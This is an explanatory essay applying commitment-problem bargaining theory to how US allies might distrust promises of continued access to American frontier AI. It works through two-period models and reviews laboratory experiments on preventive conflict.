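# Commitment problems and early bargaining between allies and a rising AI leader

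## Why might an ally distrust the promises of a friendly AI leader?

A *commitment problem* arises when a deal that both parties prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Political scientists developed the idea mainly to explain wars between rivals, but it also applies, with some changes, to friendly states. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the members of the European Union depend heavily on the United States for the strongest artificial intelligence (AI). If AI becomes a major source of wealth and military strength, Washington will be able to demand much more from these allies in a few years than it can today, and they cannot be sure it will still keep the promises it makes now.

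Suppose a potter is considering moving her kiln next to a friend's clay pit. The friend sincerely offers to sell her clay at today's price for as long as she likes. Three other pits are within a day's journey, so he has good reason to want her business. But both know that the other pits will run out within five years. He could then double the price, and she would still pay because her only alternative would be to give up pottery. No court will enforce his promise. Even if she trusts his character, she may turn him down and spend her savings digging a worse pit of her own. She then works with poor clay and he loses a customer, although a lasting deal at today's price would have been better for both.

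The obstacle to the deal is a *power shift*, an expected change in what each party could get if the bargain broke down. The potter's fallback is about to get worse, but her friend's is not. Economists study a closely related situation called the hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment that is worth little outside the relationship and the other can then reopen the terms. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell connects the two and finds the same logic in coups, civil wars, and political parties that write rigid laws because they expect to lose the next election.

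### Why parties who would gain from a deal fail to make one

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so both could do better by agreeing beforehand to whatever the war would have settled. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. In his example, two players divide $100. They can agree on a split, or either can force a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. The fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

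Those splits make up the *bargaining range*, the set of divisions that both parties prefer to a breakdown. More generally, suppose side A would win a fight with probability *p*, and the fight would do the two sides harm worth *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of the stake. A's share in a workable deal can then lie anywhere between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of the range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total harm from fighting. As long as a breakdown does some harm, the stake is divisible and neither side likes gambling, the range is never empty. So a failure to agree needs an explanation, and Fearon thinks two explanations are sound.

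One reason is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misrepresent them. If both players in the $100 game felt certain of winning, each would hold out for $80, and no split could satisfy both. Talking does little to resolve this because neither has much reason to believe the other. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew far better than Russia how the two armies compared. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

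The other explanation is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has secrets. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not push too hard in the Balkans. But everyone could see that a stronger Russia would push harder anyway and that Austria would then have to accept it, so the promise was hardly worth making. Fearon claims only that this made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. He also considers the explanation that some stakes cannot be divided, but finds it less compelling. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this is really a commitment problem too, because even then there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, but they cannot bind themselves to one.

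The two explanations, private information and commitment problems, call for different remedies. Inspections and frank talks can reduce private information, but they do little where both sides already agree on the facts. Sometimes they make matters worse. Powell points out that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. It is less clear how much real conflict each explanation accounts for. Powell describes the emphasis on commitment as a research "bet" made on limited evidence, and no theorem rules out the informational explanation.

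An ally can be right about the leader's good intentions and still have reason to distrust its promises. In Fearon's model, the parties understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, so the incentive to go back on the deal comes from the situation alone. Real motives do change, which gives the ally a second reason for doubt. New people take office, and the same people's aims may change once great power is within reach. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the type shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They discuss how the United States might reassure its adversaries, but the problem also applies to allies, on the modest assumption that an American election can change policy towards friends as well as enemies.

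### The leader, its companies and its allies

The *leader* in this bargain is the friendly state whose AI capabilities are pulling ahead, in practice the United States. An *ally* is a state on good terms with the leader that expects its own relative power to fall, and it corresponds to the declining party in the models. Most of these allies are also *middle powers*, states with real economic or technical weight that do not build the strongest AI systems. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) more bluntly call the United States and China "producer states" and every other country, to varying degrees, a "dependent state".

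AI computing power is concentrated in one country and a few private firms. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracking page by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

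The leader's government mostly does not own the assets that give the country its lead, but it can restrict what their owners sell. A company usually wants more foreign customers, while its government may want to keep a capability away from rivals or use access as leverage. When the two disagree, the government can require a licence, so a supplier can keep its promises to an ally only if its government permits it. In June 2026 the US government required licences for two models made by the American developer Anthropic. Users in allied countries lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, had no remedy under their contracts.

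Allies depend on American firms for more than models. An ally that wants its own AI needs chips to train it and data centres to run it, and American firms supply much of both. Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors and so remains exposed to American jurisdiction, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks government-backed projects that aim at national control over AI. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in the first edition of April 2026 to 37% in an update with data as of June. Some governments may therefore be trying to reduce their dependence,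 although a project can use American chips without naming an American partner.

### What changes when the stronger party is a friend

Fearon and Powell wrote about fighting, and neither of these works applies the argument to allies or to AI. Powell's general version is easier to extend to them, because the power a party uses to impose a division can be military, economic or political, so long as using it involves some loss. Extending the argument still assumes that the leader and its ally each have such power to use against the other, and that no court or third state can make either keep its promises.

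Repeated dealings give friends some ability to enforce promises that enemies can lack. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition does not help them, however long they expect to share a town, because the victim of a betrayal would be dead and unable to retaliate. An ally survives a broken promise and can respond by buying elsewhere or cooperating less on matters the leader cares about. This leverage presumably weakens as the gap between them widens, because the ally has less to withhold that the leader still needs.

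At present the allies have things the leader needs. They face many of the same adversaries, so a weak ally is a loss to the leader too. The American industry also relies on imports. Brookings lists optics, wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that print chips among the goods that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply. A breakdown would therefore hurt both sides badly. In the $100 game, larger losses from a breakdown widen the bargaining range, which improves the chances that leader and ally can find a deal. But a wide range also gives the stronger party more room to push the division its own way without driving the weaker one to walk out.

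The largest difference between allies and the rivals in these models is that nobody expects an ally such as Canada to attack the United States over AI. In the models, the declining state can attack while it is still strong, which gives the rising state a reason to offer concessions. Without that threat, the worst outcome in the models disappears, but the declining state also loses its main source of bargaining power. The more likely problem between allies is that the weaker one pays for an inferior duplicate of a system it could have bought, or declines to build its hospitals and ministries around a system it might lose, and both countries forgo the gains.

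An ally may distrust a friendly AI leader's promises because it fears becoming dependent on the leader, more than because it fears invasion. Even between rivals, fear of invasion matters less than one might think. Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. His example is the Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have become a major oil power with leverage over the United States, which depended on oil. An ally that buys its AI from one foreign source is in a position somewhat like that of the United States in this example.

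The leader's hold over an ally can take several forms. The ally may get worse terms, such as higher prices, weaker versions or later release. It may lose access altogether, perhaps as a side effect of a policy aimed at another country. Or the leader may threaten to cut off access to extract a concession on trade or foreign policy. Brookings forecasts that if the middle powers started an independent effort, Washington could threaten licence conditions on advanced chips, tighten the rules in cloud contracts or use security relationships to discourage countries from joining. In each case the ally would keep its formal sovereignty but lose some practical control over the technology it depends on.

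Patell and Guest discuss a more serious fear among adversaries, that the United States might use AI to threaten another country's survival after gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to secure its preferred outcomes and keep that position indefinitely. They stress that such a lead may be technically impossible. Allies face a commitment problem even if it is, because a much smaller shift in power is enough to make today's terms look generous to the leader.

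It is hard to say how much smaller, and easy to overstate the present exposure. Woodward and Rogoyski worry about it but describe it as a future problem in their own field of cyber defence, where basic security failings account for most successful break-ins. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expect that the gap between middle and great powers may grow, while the leading powers keep depending on resources and partners abroad.

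### The vocabulary of the bargain

Much depends on what an ally can get without the leader's agreement. Its *outside option* is what it gets if it leaves the bargain for good, and its *inside option* is what it gets while the bargain is unsettled. A government whose ministries keep using the current models while it negotiates over future access has a good inside option, even if its outside option is poor. The *lock-in payoff* is the most a party can secure for itself now, at some cost, without the other's consent. For the potter, it is the value of the pit she digs herself. For an ally, all of these vary with the *frontier premium*, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives. Losing the best systems is a nuisance if the premium is small, but could set back a whole economy if it is large and growing.

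The leader can offer *assured access*, a promise that an ally will keep the use of the leader's strongest AI systems. It can also offer *restraint*, a choice not to use superior power against others. Patell and Guest use "restraint" more narrowly, for a decision not to threaten the survival of adversaries. Both offers concern the future, so they need to be credible, by which Patell and Guest mean that the other side believes the leader will uphold them. Game theorists also require that keeping the promise still be in the leader's interest when the time comes. A *front-loaded deal* depends less on belief because it gives the declining party most of its benefit before power shifts.

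An ally that doubts the promise can respond in several ways, which can overlap. *Bandwagoning* means aligning with the stronger state in return for protection or a share of the gains. *Balancing* means building power, alone or with others, to offset the stronger state. *Non-military preventive pressure* means using economic, legal or diplomatic action to slow, limit or put conditions on the leader's rise before it is complete. *Hedging* means giving something up to keep ties and alternatives open, as insurance against several outcomes. The potter would be hedging if she bought her friend's clay all week and dug at her own pit on Sundays.

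## When does a coming shift in power make agreement impossible?

Whether the potter should dig her own pit depends on how good her alternatives are today, how much worse they will be in five years, and how much harm a quarrel with her friend would do. A model with just two periods, today and tomorrow, is enough to put numbers on all three. In this model, a deal can survive even a steep loss of power if the stronger party can pay enough of the price in advance.

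### Dividing a prize today and tomorrow

In each period, a declining party, A, and a rising party, B, divide a prize worth 1. They can agree on a split, or either can start a conflict, which A wins with probability *p*<sub>H</sub> today but only *p*<sub>L</sub> tomorrow. The winner takes the prize in every period that remains. A conflict reduces A's total payoff by *c*<sub>A</sub> and B's by *c*<sub>B</sub>, whenever it happens. Both parties know all of this, including the size and date of the shift. (An uncertain shift changes the calculation, because waiting may then be worthwhile.) They value tomorrow's prize as much as today's. They can carry out a split of today's prize immediately, but promises about tomorrow's prize are not binding.

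If A acts today, it has a chance *p*<sub>H</sub> of winning two prizes and it pays *c*<sub>A</sub>. Acting is therefore worth

2*p*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>.

The value of peace to A depends partly on what A would get tomorrow. A conflict tomorrow would give A *p*<sub>L</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> and B 1 − *p*<sub>L</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>, so neither will accept less. If A makes the final offer, which B can only take or refuse, A offers B just enough to prevent a conflict and keeps the rest, *p*<sub>L</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If B makes the final offer, A gets only *p*<sub>L</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, or nothing if that is below zero. Real bargaining would presumably end somewhere in between.

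The most that B can hand over today is the whole of today's prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *p*<sub>L</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> to A, and agreement fails whenever

2*p*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> > 1 + *p*<sub>L</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The same condition is easier to interpret as *p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub> > (1 − *p*<sub>H</sub>) + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The power shift, on the left, must exceed B's chance of winning today plus the total cost of a conflict. So the weaker A already is, the larger the shift needed to prevent a deal.

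If a conflict reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 and A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 today to 0.2 tomorrow, starting the conflict today is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A. Tomorrow A can get at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and only if it makes the offer. To accept a deal, A would therefore need 1.2 today, but only 1 is available. If B makes tomorrow's offer, A gets 0.1 then and would need 1.4 today.

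Yet both would gain from an enforceable deal. A conflict today leaves A with 1.5 and B with 0.3, which wastes 0.2 of the two prizes. If A instead received 0.8 in each period, A would have 1.6 and B would have 0.4. But A can see today that B would not settle for the agreed 0.2 tomorrow, when it could get 0.7 by fighting.

Now suppose A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Acting today is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 to A. If A makes tomorrow's offer, it gets 0.4 tomorrow, so it needs 0.7 today. If B makes tomorrow's offer, A gets 0.2 tomorrow, so it needs 0.9 today. Both amounts are less than today's prize of 1, and B is willing to give up either one because it ends up with 0.9 over the two periods, compared with 0.7 from a conflict. In this front-loaded deal, A takes 70 to 90% of today's prize, more than its present strength alone would justify, because it expects little tomorrow.

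Between these two cases, whether a deal is possible can depend on who makes tomorrow's offer. If A's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.3, acting is worth 1.3 to A. A then needs 0.9 today if it will make tomorrow's offer, and 1.1 if B will. Only the first deal is possible. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) uses a two-period model of this kind in which the rising party makes every offer. With no discounting, and in the notation used here, its condition for war is 2*p*<sub>H</sub> > 1 + *p*<sub>L</sub>. The costs drop out because A loses *c*<sub>A</sub> either way, through the conflict if it fights today or through worse terms if it waits. A leader that is certain to dictate terms later therefore has to concede more now, and may be unable to concede enough.

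### Conflict as one of many ways to lock in a share

Nothing in this arithmetic requires a war. The amount 2*p*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> is one example of a lock-in payoff, and any other would do as well. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, drew a general condition from existing models of coups, civil wars and other conflicts. Let *V* be the present value of everything that the parties will ever have to divide, and let *M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) and *M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) be what each can lock in at time *t*. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a party gives to the next period relative to this one, so that a very patient party has a δ close to 1. In Powell's 2006 article the condition, with his letters changed to match these, is

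δ*M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*+1) − *M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) > *V* − [*M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*)].

The left side is the growth, from one period to the next, in what the rising party can lock in. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount left over after each party has received what it could secure alone. Bargaining must break down if this growth is larger than the surplus.

Powell gives a second reading that may be easier to remember. If what A can lock in today plus what B can lock in tomorrow exceeds everything there is to divide, no agreement can satisfy both. In the first case above, A can lock in 1.5 today and B can lock in 0.7 tomorrow, for a total of 2.2, but there is only 2 to share. In the second case, the amounts are 1.1 and 0.6, which leaves 0.3 over.

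If the condition holds at some point along every efficient path, no equilibrium avoids the waste. A deal may also fall through for other reasons, so the condition is sufficient for breakdown but not necessary.

The condition concerns changes in power, so the problem arises when the gap between the parties is about to widen. Powell notes that if the parties face the same situation in every period and are patient enough, efficient agreements always exist, however unequal the parties are. Canada, for example, has long been much weaker than the United States, but that stable gap gives neither side a reason to break a deal that already reflects it.

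Powell's example of political parties that write rigid laws resembles an ally's position more closely than any war does. The example comes from Rui de Figueiredo's study of two parties that alternate in office. A party in office can protect its policy with rigid procedures, such as letting courts review an agency's decisions, but the policy then works less well. If the parties expect to hold office about equally often, each leaves the other's policies alone because the other could retaliate once in office. But a party that rarely wins cannot retaliate often enough to deter the other, so it protects its policy while it is in office. De Figueiredo also found that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto (a governor's power to strike out individual spending items) when their hold on the legislature was weak.

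An ally that pays for an inferior national AI system is doing something similar. This comparison is an inference, and it assumes that the ally's ability to retaliate will fade, as it does for a party that is seldom in office. De Figueiredo's party is weak over the long run but controls the legislature when it acts, so it can lock in a good deal, whereas an ally may never have that kind of control.

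The model also assumes that a lock-in lasts, so that whoever wins today keeps the prize tomorrow. If a conflict decides only today's prize, and the parties bargain over tomorrow's as they would have anyway, A gains at most *p*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> by acting now. That is less than 1, so B can always match it and the commitment problem disappears. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a related objection to the whole theory. If a war starts because a promise is not credible, the theory has to explain how fighting makes it credible. Destroying the other side would do so, but 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total victory. In their own model, which concerns surprise attacks, a large and rapid shift in power is not enough to cause war. Peace fails when neither side can credibly threaten to fight for long, because both would rather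 settle early.

This objection is a serious one for AI. A national model that is good enough this year may be obsolete in two years, and its owner would then have to negotiate again with less money. An ally's lock-in payoff is the value of what it still has after the shift. A factory or a trained workforce might keep most of its original value, while a single model could lose nearly all of it.

### Slow shifts, and shifts that the parties can bargain over

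Powell's condition applies to one period at a time, so slow shifts appear harmless. Powell suspects that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war this way, although he adds that realistic numbers for such a simple model are hard to find. But Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, allows the shift to continue over any number of periods and finds that a relatively slow one can cause war if it persists, though the war may come only after some delay.

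Even a gradual shift in power can prevent agreement if it lasts long enough, as an example in Powell's framework rather than Krainin's own shows. Suppose the prize arrives every year without end, a conflict would destroy a fifth of it each year, and A loses three percentage points of strength a year for ten years. Each year's loss is far smaller than the 20 points a conflict would destroy, but the total loss of 30 points is larger. While the shift lasts, B can offer A at most ten years' worth of prizes. If both sides are patient enough, those ten years matter little compared with all the years that follow, and A would rather fight at the start. If they were less patient, they could still reach a deal despite the same shift. An ally should therefore consider how far a leader's rise will eventually go as well as how fast it is happening.

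So far the shift in power has come from outside the bargaining, but states often bargain over the things that make them strong. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies two states dividing territory that also affects who would win a war. Each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Even so, the conceding state in the model never fights, so long as small concessions cause only small changes in strength, because the other state makes each demand just small enough that giving in is no worse than fighting.

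The conceding state can still lose everything. Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the states begin with half each, δ is 0.9, and the damage a war would do to the conceding state equals what the whole territory yields in one period. Under Fearon's equations, as Powell sets them out, each demand is then for one hundredth of the territory. After forty such demands, war is worth nothing to the conceding state, and the next demand can take all the territory it has left.

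A large enough jump in power changes this. If one particular concession, say a mountain pass, greatly improves the other side's chances, the conceding state may fight sooner than give it up. In Fearon's version a jump of any size can do it when the parties are patient. Powell shows that this depends on treating the cost of war as a fixed sum, which becomes trivial beside an endless stream of benefits. If war destroys a fraction *d* of those benefits instead, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*). That is 11 percentage points when war destroys a tenth, and 50 points when it destroys a third. An ally giving a leader data, talent or the output of its specialised factories may therefore slide a long way without reaching a concession worth a rupture. (Fearon had territory in mind, and the extension assumes that these assets add to the leader's bargaining power bit by bit.)

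Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that a shift slow enough for piecemeal adjustment leads to a series of small concessions rather than war. Krainin shows that this cannot hold for every slow shift. In Fearon's model, the stronger side sets the pace and can ask for less whenever asking for more would provoke a fight. But a state whose strength comes from its growth rate gets stronger whether or not it asks for anything. So it matters a great deal whether a leader can slow its own rise, or share or give back some of the power it gains.

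Chadefaux asks why the rising state does not give up some of its future power. In his version of the two-period bargain, the parties divide both the prize and a stock of resources that determines who would win tomorrow. War then never happens in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. In the first case above, A's chance of winning was due to fall from 0.8 to 0.2. If A makes tomorrow's offer, B can hand over enough power today to keep that chance from falling below 0.4. A then expects 0.5 tomorrow, which together with the whole of today's prize equals the 1.5 that acting is worth to A. If B makes tomorrow's offer, it has to leave A with a chance of 0.6. In either case B gets 0.5 over the two periods, compared with 0.3 from a conflict.

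States have made bargains like this. Chadefaux cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of five powers when the United States was on course to overtake Britain. It required destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German production of coal and steel, both materials of war, under a common authority and left the German economy free to grow. Chadefaux suspects that such cases are more common than they look, because a state that expects trouble may quietly hold back from growing stronger.

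He lists many exceptions himself, and several seem to apply to AI, though he does not discuss it. Some sources of strength, such as knowledge and experience, are almost impossible to hand over. Others, like a first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided, so the rising state can only give up too much or too little. A rising state that cares less about the future than the declining one may refuse to give up power today for peace tomorrow. Giving up power to reassure one state also weakens the rising state against all the others, and this matters more the more of them it faces. Washington could hardly slow its AI industry to please Tokyo without considering the effect on its position against Beijing. Sharing the technology with Tokyo would weaken that position less, so long as the technology did not leak.

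### Why an ally with little to lock in settles

Writers who apply this theory to AI have mostly considered rivals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. For allies, the theory suggests that agreement is more likely, because in the model it fails only if the declining party is strong now. An ally that could secure little today by breaking with the leader has no better choice than to accept the leader's terms, even if it knows that they will get worse. This is an inference from the models, and none of the works discussed here draws it for allies or for AI. It assumes that an ally compares a deal with whatever it could secure through a damaging break, such as withholding a key supply or building its own system.

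In the most demanding test, the ally loses everything (*p*<sub>L</sub> is zero), the costs stay at 0.1 each, and only the ally's current strength varies.

| Ally's chance today (*p*<sub>H</sub>) | Value of acting today | Needed today if the ally makes tomorrow's offer | Needed today if the leader makes it | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
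| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Only if the ally makes tomorrow's offer |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | No |

A deal is easy to find even with an ally that has a 20% chance of winning today and is about to lose all its power. The leader can secure its consent with 20 to 30% of today's prize, depending on which of the two versions applies. In the version with the higher share, the ally gets 0.3 out of a total of 2, and nothing tomorrow. If the ally would lose 0.4 from a rupture instead of 0.1, acting would be worth nothing to it and the leader would not have to give it anything. Large losses from a rupture hold an alliance together partly by removing the weaker side's alternatives.

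Powell's longer model gives a partly similar result. The declining party fights if δΔ > (1 − δ)*p* + *c*<sub>A</sub> + δ*c*<sub>B</sub>, where Δ is the shift in one period, *p* is the *rising* party's present chance of winning, and the costs now recur in every period. With δ at 0.9 and costs of 0.05 each, a declining party with an 80% chance of winning fights if it is about to lose 13 percentage points, while one with a 20% chance fights only if it is about to lose more than 19 of its 20 points.

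But the term for present strength shrinks as the parties become more patient, and in the limit only the losses from conflict remain. A party whose chance is about to fall from 0.3 to 0.1 would then fight, because that drop of 0.2 exceeds the 0.1 that the two sides together would lose in a conflict. In the two-period model the same party settles easily, so the threshold near one half in the table results from the short horizon. In both models, however, a party cannot lose more than it has. If everything an ally could lock in is worth less than the two sides together would lose in a rupture, no power shift will make it break away.

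A growing prize has much the same effect as a long horizon, and with AI this may be the more important qualification. Suppose tomorrow's prize is worth five times today's, and the ally's chance of winning falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Acting today is worth 6 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.7 to the ally. Peace is worth at most 1 today plus 5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 tomorrow, or 1.6 in total. Agreement fails even though the ally was weak from the start, because today's prize is too small to make up for the share of tomorrow's that the ally would lose by waiting. If the two prizes were equal, the same ally would accept a deal.

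That result requires an ally that can act now to secure nearly a third of a prize that mostly does not exist yet. Most allies probably could not. A government that builds a national model can use that model, but has no particular claim on what the leader's companies later earn from better ones. A country comes closer if it makes something that the leader will still need later and that the country could refuse to sell. Europe, Japan and South Korea have chip suppliers, so they have more to lock in than an ally that only buys.

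Governments can also break off a deal that would suit their country. In Powell's model, a state has two factions, and the one in office decides whether to fight. It may fight if winning would help it stay in power, even though both factions could do better under a settlement, because it can't trust its opponents to share the gains once they take over. An ally's government might likewise defy Washington to win an election. This is less likely in a weak state, because in the model the temptation to fight grows with the chance of winning.

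## Do experiments and conflict data support the theory?

The theory predicts that a party about to lose enough bargaining power will refuse even the whole of today's prize, while a party facing a slightly smaller loss will accept a generous offer. Researchers can't vary how fast Russia was growing before 1914, so they have paid students to face the same choice in a laboratory, and have separately looked for evidence of this behavior in the record of wars. The students respond to power shifts in the predicted direction, but much less sharply than the theory implies. The evidence from states points the same way but is harder to interpret.

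### Students who can fight before they weaken

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a University of Nottingham discussion paper, reports the experiment closest to the two-period model. Pairs of students in Nanjing divided 10 tokens and then another 10. The rising player proposed each split, and the declining player could accept or reject it. If the declining player rejected a split at either stage, both splits were cancelled, each player lost 5 tokens, and a lottery gave all 20 tokens to one of them. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning the lottery in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

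Rejecting the first offer was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average, while the rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage. The declining player could expect nothing more after that, because a rejection in the second stage would put the first 10 tokens back at risk. So a declining player who cared only about average earnings should always have rejected the first offer. The students rejected it in 56.6% of rounds.

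In another version, the declining player started with a 70% chance, which made rejection worth 9 tokens on average. An offer of 9 or 10 should then have kept the peace every time, but declining players still rejected the first offer in 41.0% of rounds. The difference between the two rejection rates is statistically significant but far smaller than the theory predicts, since players should always have rejected in one version and never in the other. Part of the reason may be the small stakes. One token was worth about three US cents, and in both versions the average value of rejecting differed from an offer of 10 by only one token. A cautious student might well have preferred a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average.

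Both players knew all the numbers, so private information about strength cannot explain the fights. The rising player could not attack, so students who rejected the first offer gave up a division of the tokens but did not risk invasion. Their position was therefore more like an ally's than the word "war" suggests, and their instructions did not use that word.

Abbink and colleagues ran seven versions in all, with 470 students. The observed rate in the table is the share of rounds in which the declining player rejected the first offer.

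| Version | Students | Average value of rejecting at once, in tokens | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift (baseline) | 80 | 11 | 100% | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | 80 | 9 | 0% | 41.0% |
| Large shift, binding promises | 70 | 11 | 0% | 44.3% |
| Large shift, conversation beforehand | 80 | 11 | 100% | 28.9% |
| Large shift, same partner for 20 rounds | 80 | 11 | 100% | 37.4% |
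| Large shift, fighting costs 9 tokens | 40 | 7 | 0% | 26.8% |
| Large shift, fighting costs 1 token | 40 | 15 | 100% | 71.8% |

The version with binding promises tests the commitment problem most directly. In the baseline, the rising player announced a plan for the second stage but could abandon it. These announcements had no measurable effect on the declining players, who were right to ignore them because the average second-stage offer was 0.47 tokens out of 10. When the computer carried out the announced plan automatically, fights became less common. They remained frequent partly because many rising players promised too little. In 42.2% of rounds, the two offers together came to less than the 11 tokens that rejection was worth. Declining players rejected 59.8% of those packages, compared with 31.8% of the more generous ones.

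When rising players in the laboratory could make binding promises, declining players got the gain, although in theory rising players should keep all of it. Declining players' average earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens, while rising players' earnings barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.6. If AI leaders bargained like these students, they would have less reason to bind themselves than the models suggest, and their allies would have more reason to ask them to.

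Conversation reduced fighting even though nothing the players said was binding. They had two minutes to exchange typed messages before each round, and many agreed to divide the total equally, either as 10 tokens now and none later or as 5 each time. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 66.1% of the time without conversation and 31.2% of the time with it. Accepting 5 tokens when a fight is worth 11 is hard to explain unless the declining player expects more later. So the messages seem to have created some trust, although Abbink and colleagues find that the formal announcements made little difference and doubt that confidence in the announcements explains the effect.

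When the cost of fighting rose to 9 tokens, fights almost disappeared in the later rounds. This was partly because the game's rules gave a player who took the first 10 tokens no reason to fight later. Such a player avoided the cost altogether, which the declining party in Chadefaux's model cannot do.

The same version also gives a reason to doubt that a party with poor alternatives will settle for little. Rejecting was worth only 7 tokens, yet declining players held out for 10, and rising players learned to pay that much. Abbink and colleagues suggest that the declining players wanted a fair division and would lose money to teach the other side a lesson. An ally's government might do the same if its voters found the leader's terms humiliating, but a result from 40 students is weak evidence for that.

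### When a longer future makes agreement harder

Repeated dealings can help allies enforce promises, but when power is shifting, a longer future also means that the side losing power spends more time in a weakened position. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested whether this second effect can make agreement less likely.

His players divided a prize worth 1 in every period. The declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 0.7 in the first period to 0.3 in all later ones. A fight reduced each side's payoff by 0.2, and the winner kept the prize for the rest of the game. The probability that the game continued after each period was 0.3 for one group of 36 students and 0.7 for another.

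Under Tingley's equations, the same fall in strength should cause a fight when the game is likely to continue but permit a deal when it is likely to end soon. If the probability of continuing is 0.7, an immediate fight is worth 2.13 to the declining player and peace is worth at most 1.56, even if the rising player gives up the whole first prize. If the probability is 0.3, a fight is worth 0.80 and peace up to 1.07.

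Each student played every other student in the session once, then repeated the whole sequence. In the first run, students in the longer and shorter games rejected first-period offers at nearly the same rate. In the second, when they knew the game better, students rejected 63% of these offers in the longer game and 51% in the shorter one. That difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = .08 in a one-sided test). The difference was larger when the rising player offered at least 0.7 of the prize, with students rejecting 61% of those offers in the longer game and 35% in the shorter one.

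Comparing only generous offers is useful because many rising players in the shorter game offered too little. The declining player in that game should have held out for 0.73, and the average offer in the second run was 0.63, so the theory predicts many of the rejections. But Tingley randomised the length of the game and let the players choose their offers, so comparing only the generous ones weakens the experiment's main protection against other explanations.

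Tingley's game involves a different kind of repetition from that of Abbink and colleagues, who found fewer fights when the same pair played together for 20 rounds, so the two results need not conflict. In Nanjing, the declining player's chance of winning returned to 80% at the start of every round, so that player could repeatedly punish a mean partner. In Tingley's game, the declining player never regained the lost strength. An ally that falls behind in AI probably won't regain its old position every few months, so Tingley's game is the closer match on that point. But allies also deal with the leader over trade, bases and intelligence, where their leverage may hold up better, and those dealings resemble the repeated rounds in Nanjing.

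Repeated dealings can also prolong conflict. If a Nanjing pair had fought in the previous round, the probability of another fight rose by more than 30 percentage points. Once the analysis accounted for past fights, the size of the first offer no longer seemed to matter.

### Measuring a shift that leaders only expected

Historical data can show what governments did when far more was at stake than in an experiment, but researchers have to measure what leaders believed and expected. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, traces the motive for preventive war to leaders' perception that their state is falling behind and their fear of what will follow. The motive's strength depends on how fast they expect their state to decline and how inferior they expect it to become. Figures on how power actually changed are a poor substitute for these expectations, because a successful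 preventive war stops the other state's rise, and the later figures may show no power shift.

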